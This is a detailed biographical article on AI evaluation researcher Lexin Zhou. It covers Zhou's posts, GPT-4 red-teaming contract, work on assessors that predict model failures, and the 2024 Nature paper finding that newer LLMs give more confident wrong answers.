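# Lexin Zhou: career and research in AI evaluation

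## Education, research posts and work testing AI models

Lexin Zhou is a computer scientist who works on AI evaluation, the study of how to measure what AI systems can do and predict where they will fail. Zhou began research as an undergraduate in Valencia, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and has been a doctoral student at Princeton University since September 2025. Since 2022, Zhou has worked mostly on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Zhou is first author of two papers in *Nature*, one from 2024 on the reliability of larger models and one from 2026 on measuring what tasks demand of a model.

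Users of an AI system most want to know whether it will answer their own question correctly. Evaluation is a research field because the usual way of scoring systems doesn't show this. Developers run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks called instances, and report the share it gets right. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 instances right, its 80% score describes its performance on that set. Its next answer doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being right, because the failures may cluster. For example, the model might get nearly every short sum right and nearly every long one wrong. A second model could also score 80% but fail on a different 200 instances. Users' questions also usually aren't in any benchmark.

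Zhou and 25 co-authors make the same complaint in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the preprint of the second *Nature* paper. They write that ordinary performance scores have shown "limited predictive power at the instance level", both inside and outside the benchmark. *ADeLe*, a Microsoft article about the same work, adds that benchmarks don't explain failures either. These researchers are proposing a replacement, so a reader may want to discount their criticism a little, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on it.

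Zhou has done red-teaming under contract for OpenAI and Meta. In red-teaming, people test a system by deliberately looking for its faults, risks and possible misuse. They can choose each question based on the last answer, whereas a benchmark puts the same questions to every model.

### Studies and posts since 2019

Most of the dates below come from two versions of Zhou's *Curriculum Vitae*, dated 25 August and 11 December 2024, and from Zhou's homepage for the move to Princeton.

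| Dates | Place and role | Supervisor or adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | Universitat Politècnica de València, bachelor's degree in data science | José Hernández-Orallo |
| June 2020 – December 2021 | Biomedical Data Science Lab, Valencia, research collaborator | Carlos Sáez |
| January 2022 – May 2023, August – November 2024 | Valencian Research Institute for AI (VRAIN), research assistant | José Hernández-Orallo |
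| July – August 2022 | Joint Research Centre, European Commission, consultant on AI evaluation | None listed |
| September 2022 – March 2023 | OpenAI, red-teaming consultant | None listed |
| June – September 2023 | Kruger AI Safety Lab, research intern | Gabriel Recchia |
| 2023–2024 | University of Cambridge, MPhil in Advanced Computer Science | Andreas Vlachos |
| January – March 2024 | Meta AI, red-teaming consultant | None listed |
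| November 2024 – August 2025 (planned end) | Microsoft Research, research assistant | Xing Xie |
| From 2 September 2025 | Princeton University, doctorate in computer science | Peter Henderson |

For the biomedical post, the Commission contract, the Kruger lab and Meta, the CVs are the only source.

Zhou's first research used patient data rather than language models. With Sáez and others at the biomedical lab, Zhou sorted Mexican COVID-19 patients into subgroups to predict the severity of their illness from what doctors knew before admission. Zhou was first author of the article, which appeared in *JMIR Public Health and Surveillance* in 2022. Zhou also worked on a smaller study of blood tests and deaths among elderly patients in intensive care.

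Zhou turned to AI evaluation in January 2022, joining VRAIN, an institute of the same university, under Hernández-Orallo. Hernández-Orallo had written *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), a book about evaluating natural and artificial intelligence. Zhou's first two papers in the field appeared that year at Evaluation Beyond Metrics, a workshop that Hernández-Orallo helped to organise. One was about small models that predict whether a large one will succeed, and the other was about how to classify the instruments that evaluators use. Spain's education ministry funded Zhou's bachelor's degree and awarded Zhou an undergraduate research fellowship in 2022. In March 2023 Zhou helped to organise the first Predictable AI event in Valencia. Zhou and Hernández-Orallo have since pursued a research programme named after the event.

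Zhou held two short posts around the end of the degree. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, hired Zhou for two months in the summer of 2022 to work on what Zhou describes only as AI evaluation. The following summer, Zhou was an intern with Recchia at the Kruger AI Safety Lab, which was at the University of Cambridge according to the August CV.

Zhou then stayed in Cambridge for a master's degree in computer science, specialising in natural language processing (the December CV also lists human-computer interaction). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the degree with a $50,000 Long-Term Future Scholarship. During this period, Zhou, Vlachos and Youmna Farag wrote a paper on assessing how constructive a dialogue is. Zhou returned to VRAIN in Valencia as an assistant in August 2024 and was there when the first *Nature* paper appeared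 on 25 September.

Zhou's post at Microsoft seems to have grown out of an existing collaboration. Hernández-Orallo visited Xing Xie at Microsoft Research Asia in July 2024 for a project under the Accelerating Foundation Models Research grant programme, and Zhou joined Xie four months later. According to Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, the same programme supported the work behind the second *Nature* paper. In December 2024, Zhou expected to stay until the following August, a total of ten months, which is rounded to a year on the homepage.

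At Princeton, too, Zhou's adviser was an earlier co-author. Peter Henderson co-wrote the 2025 preprint with Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues about six months before becoming Zhou's adviser. Henderson is an assistant professor with joint appointments in computer science and in public and international affairs, according to Lawfare's *Peter Henderson*. Zhou also works closely with Tom Griffiths, who now directs the university's Data and Intelligent Systems initiative with Arthur Spirling, according to Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026). Zhou reports being a computer scientist by training and regularly drawing on cognitive science.

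### Testing GPT-4 for OpenAI

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Zhou's contract started in September and ended in March 2023, the month GPT-4 was publicly released. Only the CVs give the contract dates, but they are consistent with OpenAI's timeline.

More than 50 outside experts took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. Following earlier work, OpenAI defined red-teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually by people who think as an attacker would. The company began with a guess about which areas carried the most risk, asked experts to probe them, adjusted the guess, and ran further rounds as it added safeguards. The testers had access to early versions of GPT-4 with few safety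 measures and to later ones with safeguards still in development. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers biased the exercise, because they were highly educated or experienced in industry and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The Valencia group had similar education or experience but not those ties.

Madhumita Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for the *Financial Times*. In *OpenAI's red team* (2023), Murgia reports that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, the work paid between $1,000 and $4,000 in total. Murgia gives no separate figures for Zhou, but if the range holds, Zhou's seven-month contract involved at most about one full week of work. Murgia lists Zhou among the interviewees as a "junior researcher working on making AI more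 socially beneficial" but doesn't quote Zhou. Hernández-Orallo speaks for Valencia in the article, and he worried about what would happen once someone connected to the internet a system like GPT-4, which was then frozen and had no memory.

Zhou was one of five GPT-4 testers from VRAIN, along with Hernández-Orallo, Cèsar Ferri, Wout Schellaert and Yael Moros, who publishes as Yael Moros-Daval. OpenAI's researchers approached the group because of its experience in evaluating AI and its earlier work with the company, according to a Spanish-language statement of 22 April (VRAIN, 2023). The team looked for risks and vulnerabilities, assessed the model's capabilities, and considered whether users might trust it too much.

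That last item is the closest to Zhou's later work. OpenAI reasoned that false answers can become more dangerous as a model improves, because people who see it get things right in areas they know come to trust it in areas where they can't check. All five members of the team and Fernando Martínez-Plumed later wrote *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), the first of the *Nature* papers, with no other co-authors.

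Neither VRAIN nor Murgia names a particular fault that Zhou or the Valencia team found in GPT-4. VRAIN says the team's work helped to identify initial risks, motivate safety research, carry out repeated tests in key areas and reduce risks in many of them, but this is nearly a translation of a passage in which OpenAI describes the effect of all the testers. In that passage, the experts identified the risks, and OpenAI then reduced many of them through technical changes, policy and enforcement. VRAIN also says the team's work gave a better picture of GPT-4's capabilities, its gains over earlier models and whether it was developing in the right direction.

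OpenAI reports that it cut the model's tendency to answer requests for forbidden content by 82% compared with GPT-3.5, the previous generation. The safeguards drew on both the outside experts' advice and data and a good deal of automated safety training, and nobody has separated their effects. OpenAI called the expert testing useful for gaining insight and "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

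The technical report confirms that Zhou took part. In the acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks its outside testers for helping at early stages of development and informing its risk assessments. It lists 41 names, including all five from Valencia, though elsewhere it counts "over 50" experts. OpenAI adds that taking part is not an endorsement of its policies or its plans for deploying the model. The VRAIN researchers' published opinion was mixed. They praised the jump in performance from GPT-3 and the effort to make the system safer, and they expected GPT-4 to take over tedious tasks, but they advised caution so that people would not come to depend on it too much.

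### Contracts and internships

Zhou's CVs describe the work for OpenAI, Meta and the European Commission as contracting or consulting, though some press accounts say that Zhou "interned" there. In August 2024 Zhou listed the OpenAI and Meta jobs under the title "Independent Contractor" and the Commission job as an "Expert Contract". In December Zhou put all three under "Research Consultancy". Zhou names an adviser for every other research post but not for these three, as one would expect of a consultant who tests a system from outside. There is some independent support in OpenAI's case, because Murgia writes about experts whom the company hired, and most of the interviewees described hourly pay. The only post Zhou calls an internship is the summer at the Kruger lab.

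Zhou's contract with Meta ran for three months in the middle of the Cambridge master's year. Zhou names neither the model nor any colleagues, so there is no way to know what Zhou tested or whether Meta acted on the results.

### The link with the Leverhulme Centre

The name of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, often appears near Zhou's, mainly because Hernández-Orallo is Director of Research there, on partial leave from the professorship in Valencia. Zhou's CVs and homepage list no post at the centre, and Zhou's master's degree, in computer science under Vlachos, was not part of it. The 2024 *Nature* paper also lists the University of Cambridge and the Leverhulme Centre as separate affiliations, alongside two Valencian ones.

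The second *Nature* paper brought a closer tie to the Leverhulme Centre. In a note of 9 March 2025, Zhou (2025) announced the preprint, called it the work "I personally feel the most excited about, to date", and pointed to an open platform where others could extend the method. Five days later, in a Bluesky post, Zhou (2025) credited the centre with starting the open community around the work. Zhou worked for Microsoft at the time. Two co-authors, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Lucy Cheke, also run a project with Hernández-Orallo at the centre on testing LLM agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) in data science. Open Philanthropy funds that project and also funded Zhou's master's degree.

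Many institutions were involved, and accounts differ on whose study it was. Cambridge Judge Business School, in *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, says the University of Cambridge led it. Microsoft credits the method to its own researchers in collaboration with Princeton and Valencia, and doesn't mention Cambridge in that sentence. Zhou was at Microsoft when the preprint appeared and at Princeton by the time *Nature* published the paper, which probably explains some of the confusion. The order of authors is a better guide than either announcement. Zhou is listed first of the 26 and Hernández-Orallo last, the position usually given to the senior researcher in this field.

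## Research on predicting when AI systems fail

Most of Zhou's papers outside *Nature* are about how to tell, before running an AI system on a task, whether it will succeed. Zhou was first author of a 2022 experiment that tried this with GPT-3 and of a position paper that developed the idea into a research programme. Zhou had a smaller role in a 2025 benchmark on which simple prediction methods did poorly.

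### Two early studies

Zhou, Romero-García and colleagues (2022), in *Subphenotyping of Mexican Patients With COVID-19 at Preadmission To Anticipate Severity Stratification*, analysed Mexican government records of 778,692 people with confirmed infections. The team split the patients into eight groups by age and sex and clustered each group by 11 yes-or-no facts, such as diabetes, smoking and pneumonia. This gave 56 clusters, which they merged into 11. Recovery rates in these 11 clusters ranged from 54% to 95%. An overall recovery rate wouldn't show this variation, just as a benchmark average doesn't show which questions a model fails. The team hoped that doctors could use the clusters to set priorities before test results came back. But they held no patients back when building the clusters, so the study doesn't show how well the clusters predict what happens to new patients.

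Zhou's other early topic was what AI benchmarks measure. *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments* (Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) classifies 23 benchmarks, competitions and data sets by 18 features, such as how realistic the tasks are. Zhou was one of four student raters, who are listed alphabetically after the other two authors, so Zhou's last place doesn't indicate seniority. About half of the instruments aimed to measure a general capability, such as common-sense reasoning, and the raters judged that other skills also affected the scores on most of these. The raters often disagreed about whether an instrument measured a capability or just performance on a task, and were unanimous on only 9 of the 23. In a chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo report ratings of 36 instruments on the same 18 features.

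Bibliographies also list a 2017 paper on auctions and a 2022 paper on sentiment analysis under the name Lexin Zhou. Neither appears in Zhou's own *Publications* list or shares a co-author with the papers that do, so they are probably by other people with the same name.

### Deciding not to run the model

*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) used an assessor, a much smaller separate model, to try to predict a model's failures before running it. A common alternative is to run the model and discard the answers to which it assigns a low probability, but the user then pays for the run even when the answer is discarded. Zhou is the first of the paper's five authors. Three of the others had proposed assessors shortly before, and the team believed this was the first study of them on language tasks.

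The task was data wrangling, which means rewriting untidy entries in a standard format, for instance turning "Jul 2nd, 2019" into "2/07/19". Each prompt contained up to ten solved examples and then the entry to convert. The method had four steps:

1. The team gathered about 232,000 records of earlier tests on four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. Each record describes the model and the prompt, and gives a score of 1 if the output matched the right answer exactly and 0 if it didn't.
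2. They described each piece of text in a prompt by 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains digits or an @ sign.
3. They trained a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote on the result, on 194,000 of the records and kept 38,000 for testing. They put all the records for any one prompt on the same side of this split, so the forest couldn't learn the answer from another model's result.
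4. For each new query, the forest outputs a probability that the large model will succeed. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the user doesn't run the large model and can do the conversion by hand.

In the test on GPT-3, the team set the threshold at 1%. The assessor rejected 5,340 queries, or 21.7%. Of these, 5,114 would have failed, which is 46% of all the failures, and 226 would have succeeded. Among the queries that remained, the share of correct answers was 69.2%, up from 55.2% without the assessor. Another 6,004 failures got through. (The paper gives a total of 24,604 queries, but its counts add up to 24,825. The difference hardly changes the percentages.)

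Zhou and colleagues estimate that rejecting 21.7% of the queries saves about the same share of the computation, since the forest needs only about 1,450 comparisons per query. The estimate is rough because it counts a query to the smallest GPT-3 the same as one to the largest, which has 500 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The smaller versions failed more often, so they probably account for more of the rejected queries, and the real saving was probably lower.

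The assessor predicted GPT-3's successes and failures nearly as well as GPT-3's own confidence, which a user can only get by running the model. Given one random success and one random failure, the assessor assigned the higher probability to the success about 92% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-3's confidence. The gap was wider on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The assessor scored 0.135 and GPT-3's confidence scored 0.110.

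It's less clear how much the assessor learned about individual entries. Success depended heavily on the number of solved examples in the prompt. In earlier work, the largest GPT-3 got 56% right with one example and almost 90% with ten. Model size also mattered. The assessor's 92% fell to about 87% when it wasn't given the model's size or identity. The team didn't test how well a simple rule based only on the number of examples and model size would do.

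### A worked example of a threshold

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a large model would answer 700 of 1,000 queries correctly and 300 wrongly. The table shows what might happen at two thresholds.

| | No assessor | Threshold 20% | Threshold 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries rejected | 0 | 180 | 280 |
| Failures caught | 0 | 150 | 220 |
| Good answers lost | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Queries run | 1,000 | 820 | 720 |
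| Correct answers among those run | 70% | 81.7% | 88.9% |

The best threshold depends on the value of a correct answer (*v*), the cost of a run (*c*) and the damage done by a wrong answer (*w*). A run is worthwhile when the probability of success is above (*c* + *w*)/(*v* + *w*). If a correct answer is worth 10 cents and a run costs 2 cents, the threshold is 20% when a wrong answer does no harm and 60% when it does 10 cents of damage. A threshold of 1%, as in the GPT-3 test, makes sense only when a run costs very little compared with the value of a correct answer and wrong answers do almost no harm.

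### The case for predictable AI

Zhou is the first of 15 authors of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which extends the idea from one task to AI in general. The final version, by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, came out in the peer-reviewed journal *Artificial Intelligence* on 30 January 2026, more than two years after the journal received the manuscript.

"Predictable Artificial Intelligence" proposes predicting "validity indicators", such as correctness, safety or response time, rather than everything a system does. Passengers in a self-driving car, for example, want to know whether they will arrive safely but don't need to know every turn in advance. The predictions can use facts about the task, the system and the user, and they can cover anything from a single query to the state of AI in several years.

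People, the AI system itself, or a separate model such as an assessor can predict when the system will fail, but each has drawbacks. People are often bad at guessing where a chatbot will fail. Getting a system's own confidence usually requires running it, and OpenAI found that training GPT-4 on human feedback made its confidence less accurate. An assessor needs many past results.

The authors define unpredictability as the smallest average error that any affordable predictor can achieve. In the simplest case:

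*Q* = min over *p̂* in *F_b* of E[ *S*( *p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v* ) ]

Here *i* is the instance, *s* the system and *u* the user. The predictor *p̂* estimates the validity *V*, and *v* is the actual outcome. *S* is a penalty for error, such as the Brier score, and *F_b* is the set of predictors that one can build on a budget *b*. On this definition, a system can become more predictable without changing if someone finds a better predictor. Some error may be unavoidable. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, the best possible predictor always gives 0.7, and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

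One of their examples comes from a competition in which AI agents had to find rewards in a virtual arena. A predictor that used only the average success rate of all agents had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own average improved this to 0.176, and a model given the agent's identity and three facts about the task, including the size and distance of the reward, reached 0.154. Most of the improvement came from information about the agent rather than the task.

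"Predictable Artificial Intelligence" concludes that predictability "should be prioritised over performance", because a human supervisor needs to know when to step in and legal liability often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. One example in the paper compares six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which performs well in 62.5% of conditions. One fails mainly on winding roads, so its passengers can choose a straighter route, while another's failures follow no obvious pattern. The first car is clearly better. But because the cars perform equally well on average, the example only shows that predictability should decide between systems with equal performance, not how much performance is worth giving up for it. Elsewhere, the paper recommends balancing the two.

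A predictable system may still be useless or harmful. Zhou and his co-authors acknowledge that it may be useless, noting that "a model that always fails is fully predictable". They therefore propose looking for the widest range of conditions in which a system both performs above a set standard and does so predictably. This rules out useless systems, since one that always fails has no such range.

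Harmful systems are a harder case. If the indicator is correctness, a model that reliably writes convincing scam emails scores well, and its predictability helps the scammer. Zhou and his co-authors would say that safety should be predicted too, but the benefit would depend on who chooses the indicators and whether anyone acts on the predictions. The performance standard is also an average, so a system could meet it and still do something disastrous on rare occasions.

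The journal version illustrates the first half of the objection with a model that sorts complaints into five departments. A model that always chooses a wrong department has an accuracy of 0 and a predictability of 1. Zhou and colleagues give a model that chooses at random a predictability of 0.20. This seems too low under their own definition, because anyone who always predicted a mistake would be right 80% of the time.

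### Scoring a model together with its assessor

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test for assessors, which the field had lacked. It scores each model together with its assessor, because ranking assessors alone would favour a model that always fails. The paper appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, with Zhou as sixth of seven authors.

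To calculate the score, they reject questions in order, starting with the lowest predicted chance of success, and track the model's accuracy on the rest. The score, which they call the "predictably valid region", is the largest share of questions a user can keep without the error rate exceeding a set tolerance. In the invented example above, a threshold of 20% keeps 82% of the queries, with an error rate of 18.3% on those, so the region is at least 82% at a tolerance of 20%. The region is zero for a model that always fails.

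The team used results from 41 LLMs, including three versions of GPT-4o, on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For each LLM, they trained 12 simple assessors that took only the question's text as input, making 492 LLM-assessor pairs. They also tested the assessors on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, to see how well they worked on questions unlike those they were trained on.

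Most of the assessors did little better than guessing, and some did worse. The best told successes from failures about 70% of the time, compared with 92% for the 2022 assessor on the same measure. At a tolerance of 20%, the best pairs could keep a good share of the questions, which isn't surprising because the best model got 75% right by itself. The share fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every assessor at tolerances below 5%, which matter most in dangerous settings. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, where different pairs did best. The models are now old and the assessors were deliberately basic, so these figures are a baseline for later methods.

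The 2022 assessor had an easier task because its test mixed prompts with different numbers of solved examples, a strong clue that the PredictaBoard assessors didn't have. Pacchiardi and colleagues overstate the earlier result by describing it as smaller LLMs "almost halving errors and computational costs". Zhou's team used decision trees rather than LLMs as assessors. They avoided 46% of the failures but rejected only about a fifth of the queries.

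Another difficulty is that an assessor for a new model has to be trained on that model's own test results. Working without Zhou, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo reduced the testing needed in *100 instances is all you need* (2024). They trained one assessor on the results of many models and ran each new model on only a small set of reference questions. On familiar kinds of question, this assessor worked about as well as one trained on the new model's full results.

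The wording of a question may also leave out things that affect the answer. *Exploring the Choice Behavior of Large Language Models* (2025), on which Zhou is fourth of six authors, tested four GPT and Llama models on a simulated question-and-answer site. The models' choices shifted with social cues, in a pattern similar to human conformity. If such cues also affect accuracy, an assessor given only the question will not account for them.

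### Readable features for judging dialogue

The PredictaBoard assessors turned each question into numbers that mostly mean nothing to a human reader. Zhou had earlier worked in Cambridge with features that people can understand. *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (Zhou, Farag and Vlachos, 2024) tried to predict whether a conversation would turn out constructively. It appeared at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The paper used six sets of features: politeness, signs of collaboration, tactics in disputes, quality of argument, density of information, and style and tone. Simple rules extracted the first two and GPT-4 the other four. One author checked 100 utterances and found GPT-4's labels 86% to 100% accurate, depending on the feature. The team then fed the features into a simple regression, in which each feature has a visible weight.

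They tested this on 542 conversations about Brexit, vaccination and veganism, 213 disputes between Wikipedia editors and 1,000 debates about deleting Wikipedia articles. The readable model clearly beat the neural models on the editors' disputes. It roughly matched the best of them on the other two sets, and did best on the 542 conversations once the team calculated the features separately for each speaker. GPT-4o did better on one of the two measures for the deletion debates.

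The task was to predict how open-minded a participant would be after a conversation. The most useful result came from splitting the 542 conversations by topic. Two of the neural models had seemed to predict well, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.39 between prediction and outcome, but these fell to about 0.1 or less within single topics because the models had learned to recognise the topic and predict its average score. The readable model with separate features for each speaker kept correlations of 0.43 to 0.46 within every topic. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.44 on Brexit but only 0.05 on vaccination. Zhou used readable features again in the 2026 *Nature* paper to describe what each question demands of a model.

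## The 2024 Nature paper on the reliability of larger models

Zhou's first paper in *Nature*, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (September 2024), tested whether newer LLMs fail where people expect them to. Zhou and colleagues compared 32 models from 2020 to 2023. The newer ones gave more correct answers and depended less on how a question was worded. But they rarely declined to answer, so they also gave more wrong answers, and they still made mistakes on easy questions.

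Developers had improved these models in two ways that might be expected to make them more reliable. They scaled them up, using larger models, more data and more computation, and shaped them up, adjusting trained models with instructions, human feedback or output filters. Zhou and his co-authors call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and work around. Early models failed at sums as simple as "20 + 183", so people didn't use them for arithmetic. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which encouraged people to trust them, but one could still fail at "Add 3913 and 92" while getting "3913 + 92 =" right.

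### Why wrong answers can increase along with right ones

Most benchmarks score a response as either correct or not. The *Nature* paper uses three categories: correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response is one that doesn't answer the question, such as a refusal, a hedge or an irrelevant continuation.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 70% |
| Avoidant | 50% | 5% |
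| Incorrect | 10% | 25% |
| Share of its answers that are correct | 80% | 74% |
| Share of its failures that are wrong answers | 17% | 83% |

On an ordinary benchmark, the newer model scores 30 points higher. It also gives two and a half times as many wrong answers, and each answer is slightly less likely to be right. If avoiding a question does no harm, the newer model is still the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be the case for drug doses but probably isn't for crossword clues.

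Zhou and his co-authors call the ratio in the last row "ultracrepidarianism", an old word for giving opinions on things one knows nothing about.

### How the study worked

The team tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. The GPT models ranged from the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, to two versions of GPT-4, which the team had helped test before its release. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in two versions, one before shaping up and one after, so the team could separate the effects of shaping up from those of scaling up.

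The questions came from five domains:

| Domain | Task | Questions | What makes a question hard | Example and its difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120: 35 |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters | "efe": 18 |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Within 27 km of Toronto: 92 |
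| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings | Shining a light through a diamond: 37 |
| Transforms | Reformat or edit information | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change | Finding the domain in an email address: 39 |

The team asked each model every question in 15 phrasings taken from or based on textbooks, exams, scientific literature and the internet. This produced about 4.2 million responses, which the team sorted with simple automatic rules.

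The difficulty scores come from the first of two human studies. Participants attempted some of the tasks and estimated how hard they were. The team used these estimates to put all five domains on one scale from 0 to 100, where 35 means that people expect 35% of people to fail. In the second study, participants looked at models' responses and marked each as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said they were unsure. The team recruited participants, most of them non-experts, through Prolific, an online platform, and paid them £9 an hour. The main article doesn't include the number of participants.

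Zhou and his co-authors then measured three things:

- **Match with human difficulty.** A model gets the top score if it answers everything correctly up to some level of difficulty and fails at everything harder. This is stricter than a correlation. A model whose accuracy slides from 90% on easy questions to 10% on hard ones has a strong correlation with difficulty, but its users have no range in which they can stop checking.
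- **Avoidance.** The team calls a response "prudent" if it is either correct or avoidant, and tracks the share of responses that are.
- **Stability across phrasings.** This is the chance that a response stays in the same category when the wording changes. Suppose two models each get 50% right. If one is always right on the same half of the questions, it scores 100. If the other is right on half the phrasings of every question, it scores 0.

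Each measure has two versions, one that separates correct responses from the rest and one that separates incorrect responses from the rest. The team averaged the resulting six indicators across the five domains.

### What the team found

In every model family, accuracy fell as questions got harder for humans, and the correlations were high except for BLOOM on addition. But there was almost no range of easy questions that the models answered without mistakes. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions of low to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level in any domain, after correcting for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

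The locality set may contain few questions that most people would find easy, since a question about the surroundings of Toronto scores 92 for difficulty. The result is more convincing for anagrams, where the scale starts with three-letter words and GPT models still made mistakes.

Avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 and the later GPT-3 models, rose slightly with GPT-3.5 and almost disappeared with GPT-4. Wrong answers replaced much of it. The change was smaller in LLaMA but in the same direction. Even among models without any shaping, larger ones gave more correct answers and also considerably more incorrect ones. Models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, although a cautious person would.

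Shaped-up models were less sensitive to how a question was phrased, though phrasing still made some difference at every level of difficulty. Certain phrasings worked better than average on hard questions and worse than average on easy ones, so a user who keeps using a phrasing because it solved a hard problem may get more mistakes on easy ones.

Participants typically accepted wrong answers as correct 10% to 40% of the time, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*. They could recognise that a question was hard, but still didn't reject enough of the answers. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were reasonably safe, probably because anyone can check them quickly. Research from UC Irvine (2025), with 301 participants, also found that people misjudge how reliable LLM answers are.

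In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a 2024 press release from UPV, a university in Valencia, Zhou said that the models' failure to avoid hard questions "puts the onus on users to detect faults during all their interactions". The second human study suggests that many users can't detect these faults. In IBM's *Large(r) language models*, Zhou said, "The bigger problem is that these newer LLMs confidently provide incorrect responses."

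### Is "less reliable" a fair description?

The paper's title is true only under some definitions of "reliable". Of the six indicators the team compared, accuracy and both versions of stability were better in shaped-up models than in raw ones. The share of prudent responses and the match between correct answers and human difficulty were worse, and the sixth indicator barely changed. Someone who wants the model most likely to answer correctly, however they phrase the question, would call the shaped-up models more reliable.

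Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, defines reliability as engineers traditionally do, as the probability that a system does what its user requires, without failure, under stated conditions. Measuring this requires knowing which questions a user asks, how often they ask them, and whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. The *Nature* paper can't establish reliability in this sense because the team had no data on how often people use each kind of prompt, and its averages give anagrams the same weight as science.

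It is also too generous to call the early models "prudent", because much of their avoidance was text that couldn't be read as an answer, which isn't a sign of caution. Zhou and his co-authors acknowledge this, and report that when shaped-up models avoided a question, they more often did so by saying that they didn't know, though not consistently. The weak links they found between avoidance and difficulty were in the last three GPT models and a few LLaMA models. So the newest GPT models avoided fewer questions, but the ones they avoided were slightly more likely to be difficult. It still makes sense to count irrelevant text separately from wrong answers, because a user can see at once that it's useless.

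The claim about larger models is better supported, but mostly for older models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, so the analysis of scale relies on LLaMA, BLOOM and the original GPT-3 models.

In the CV of August 2024, Zhou listed the paper as forthcoming in *Nature* under an earlier, more cautious title, "Scaled-up, Shaped-up, but Letting Down? Reliability Fluctuations of Large Language Model Families". The first public release of the code described the models as having "Turned Less Reliable", according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of llm-reliability*. "Fluctuations" fits the six indicators better than that wording or the published title. The abstract is also cautious, with only the claim that larger models "may have become less reliable".

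Zhou and his co-authors suspect that these effects arose because developers aimed for high benchmark scores and for models that look helpful. Benchmark scores reward getting more questions right, but not necessarily the easy ones, and the aim of looking helpful discourages hedging. In the body of the paper, they don't conclude that scaling up and shaping up must have these effects. They suggest training models on data about what people find difficult and which errors people miss, and giving models for medicine and other critical fields the option to decline to answer.

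### Reactions and checks on newer models

Outside researchers mostly praised the work but thought the models were out of date. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the study rigorous. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, of the same university, doubted that many people use LLMs for anagrams, sums or geographical puzzles, which he said are particularly hard for these models. Both regretted that the study did not include OpenAI's o1, which had come out two weeks earlier and reasons step by step before answering. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed.

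Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues ran their own checks and give dozens of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in an online document. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when given the letters "myyum", which make "yummy". On some very hard tasks, the o1 models took between 50 and more than 140 seconds to give a wrong answer.

These results are compatible with Haya Coll's. The authors looked for failures and call their examples "anecdotal", so the document shows that the newer models still had the three problems, but not how often they occurred. A rerun of the full study would have shown whether o1 made fewer easy mistakes than GPT-4.

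Neither the press release nor IBM's article includes a reply from OpenAI, Meta or BigScience. IBM, which also develops language models, quotes its engineer Bishwaranjan Bhattacharjee, who suggests asking whether people can check a model's answers quickly rather than whether bigger models are better.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Mistakes on easy questions continued into 2025. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed mistaken and ambiguous questions from simple benchmarks, checked every remaining error by hand, and found that almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark. Many of the original benchmarks were too noisy to show this, since a faulty question can look like a model's failure.

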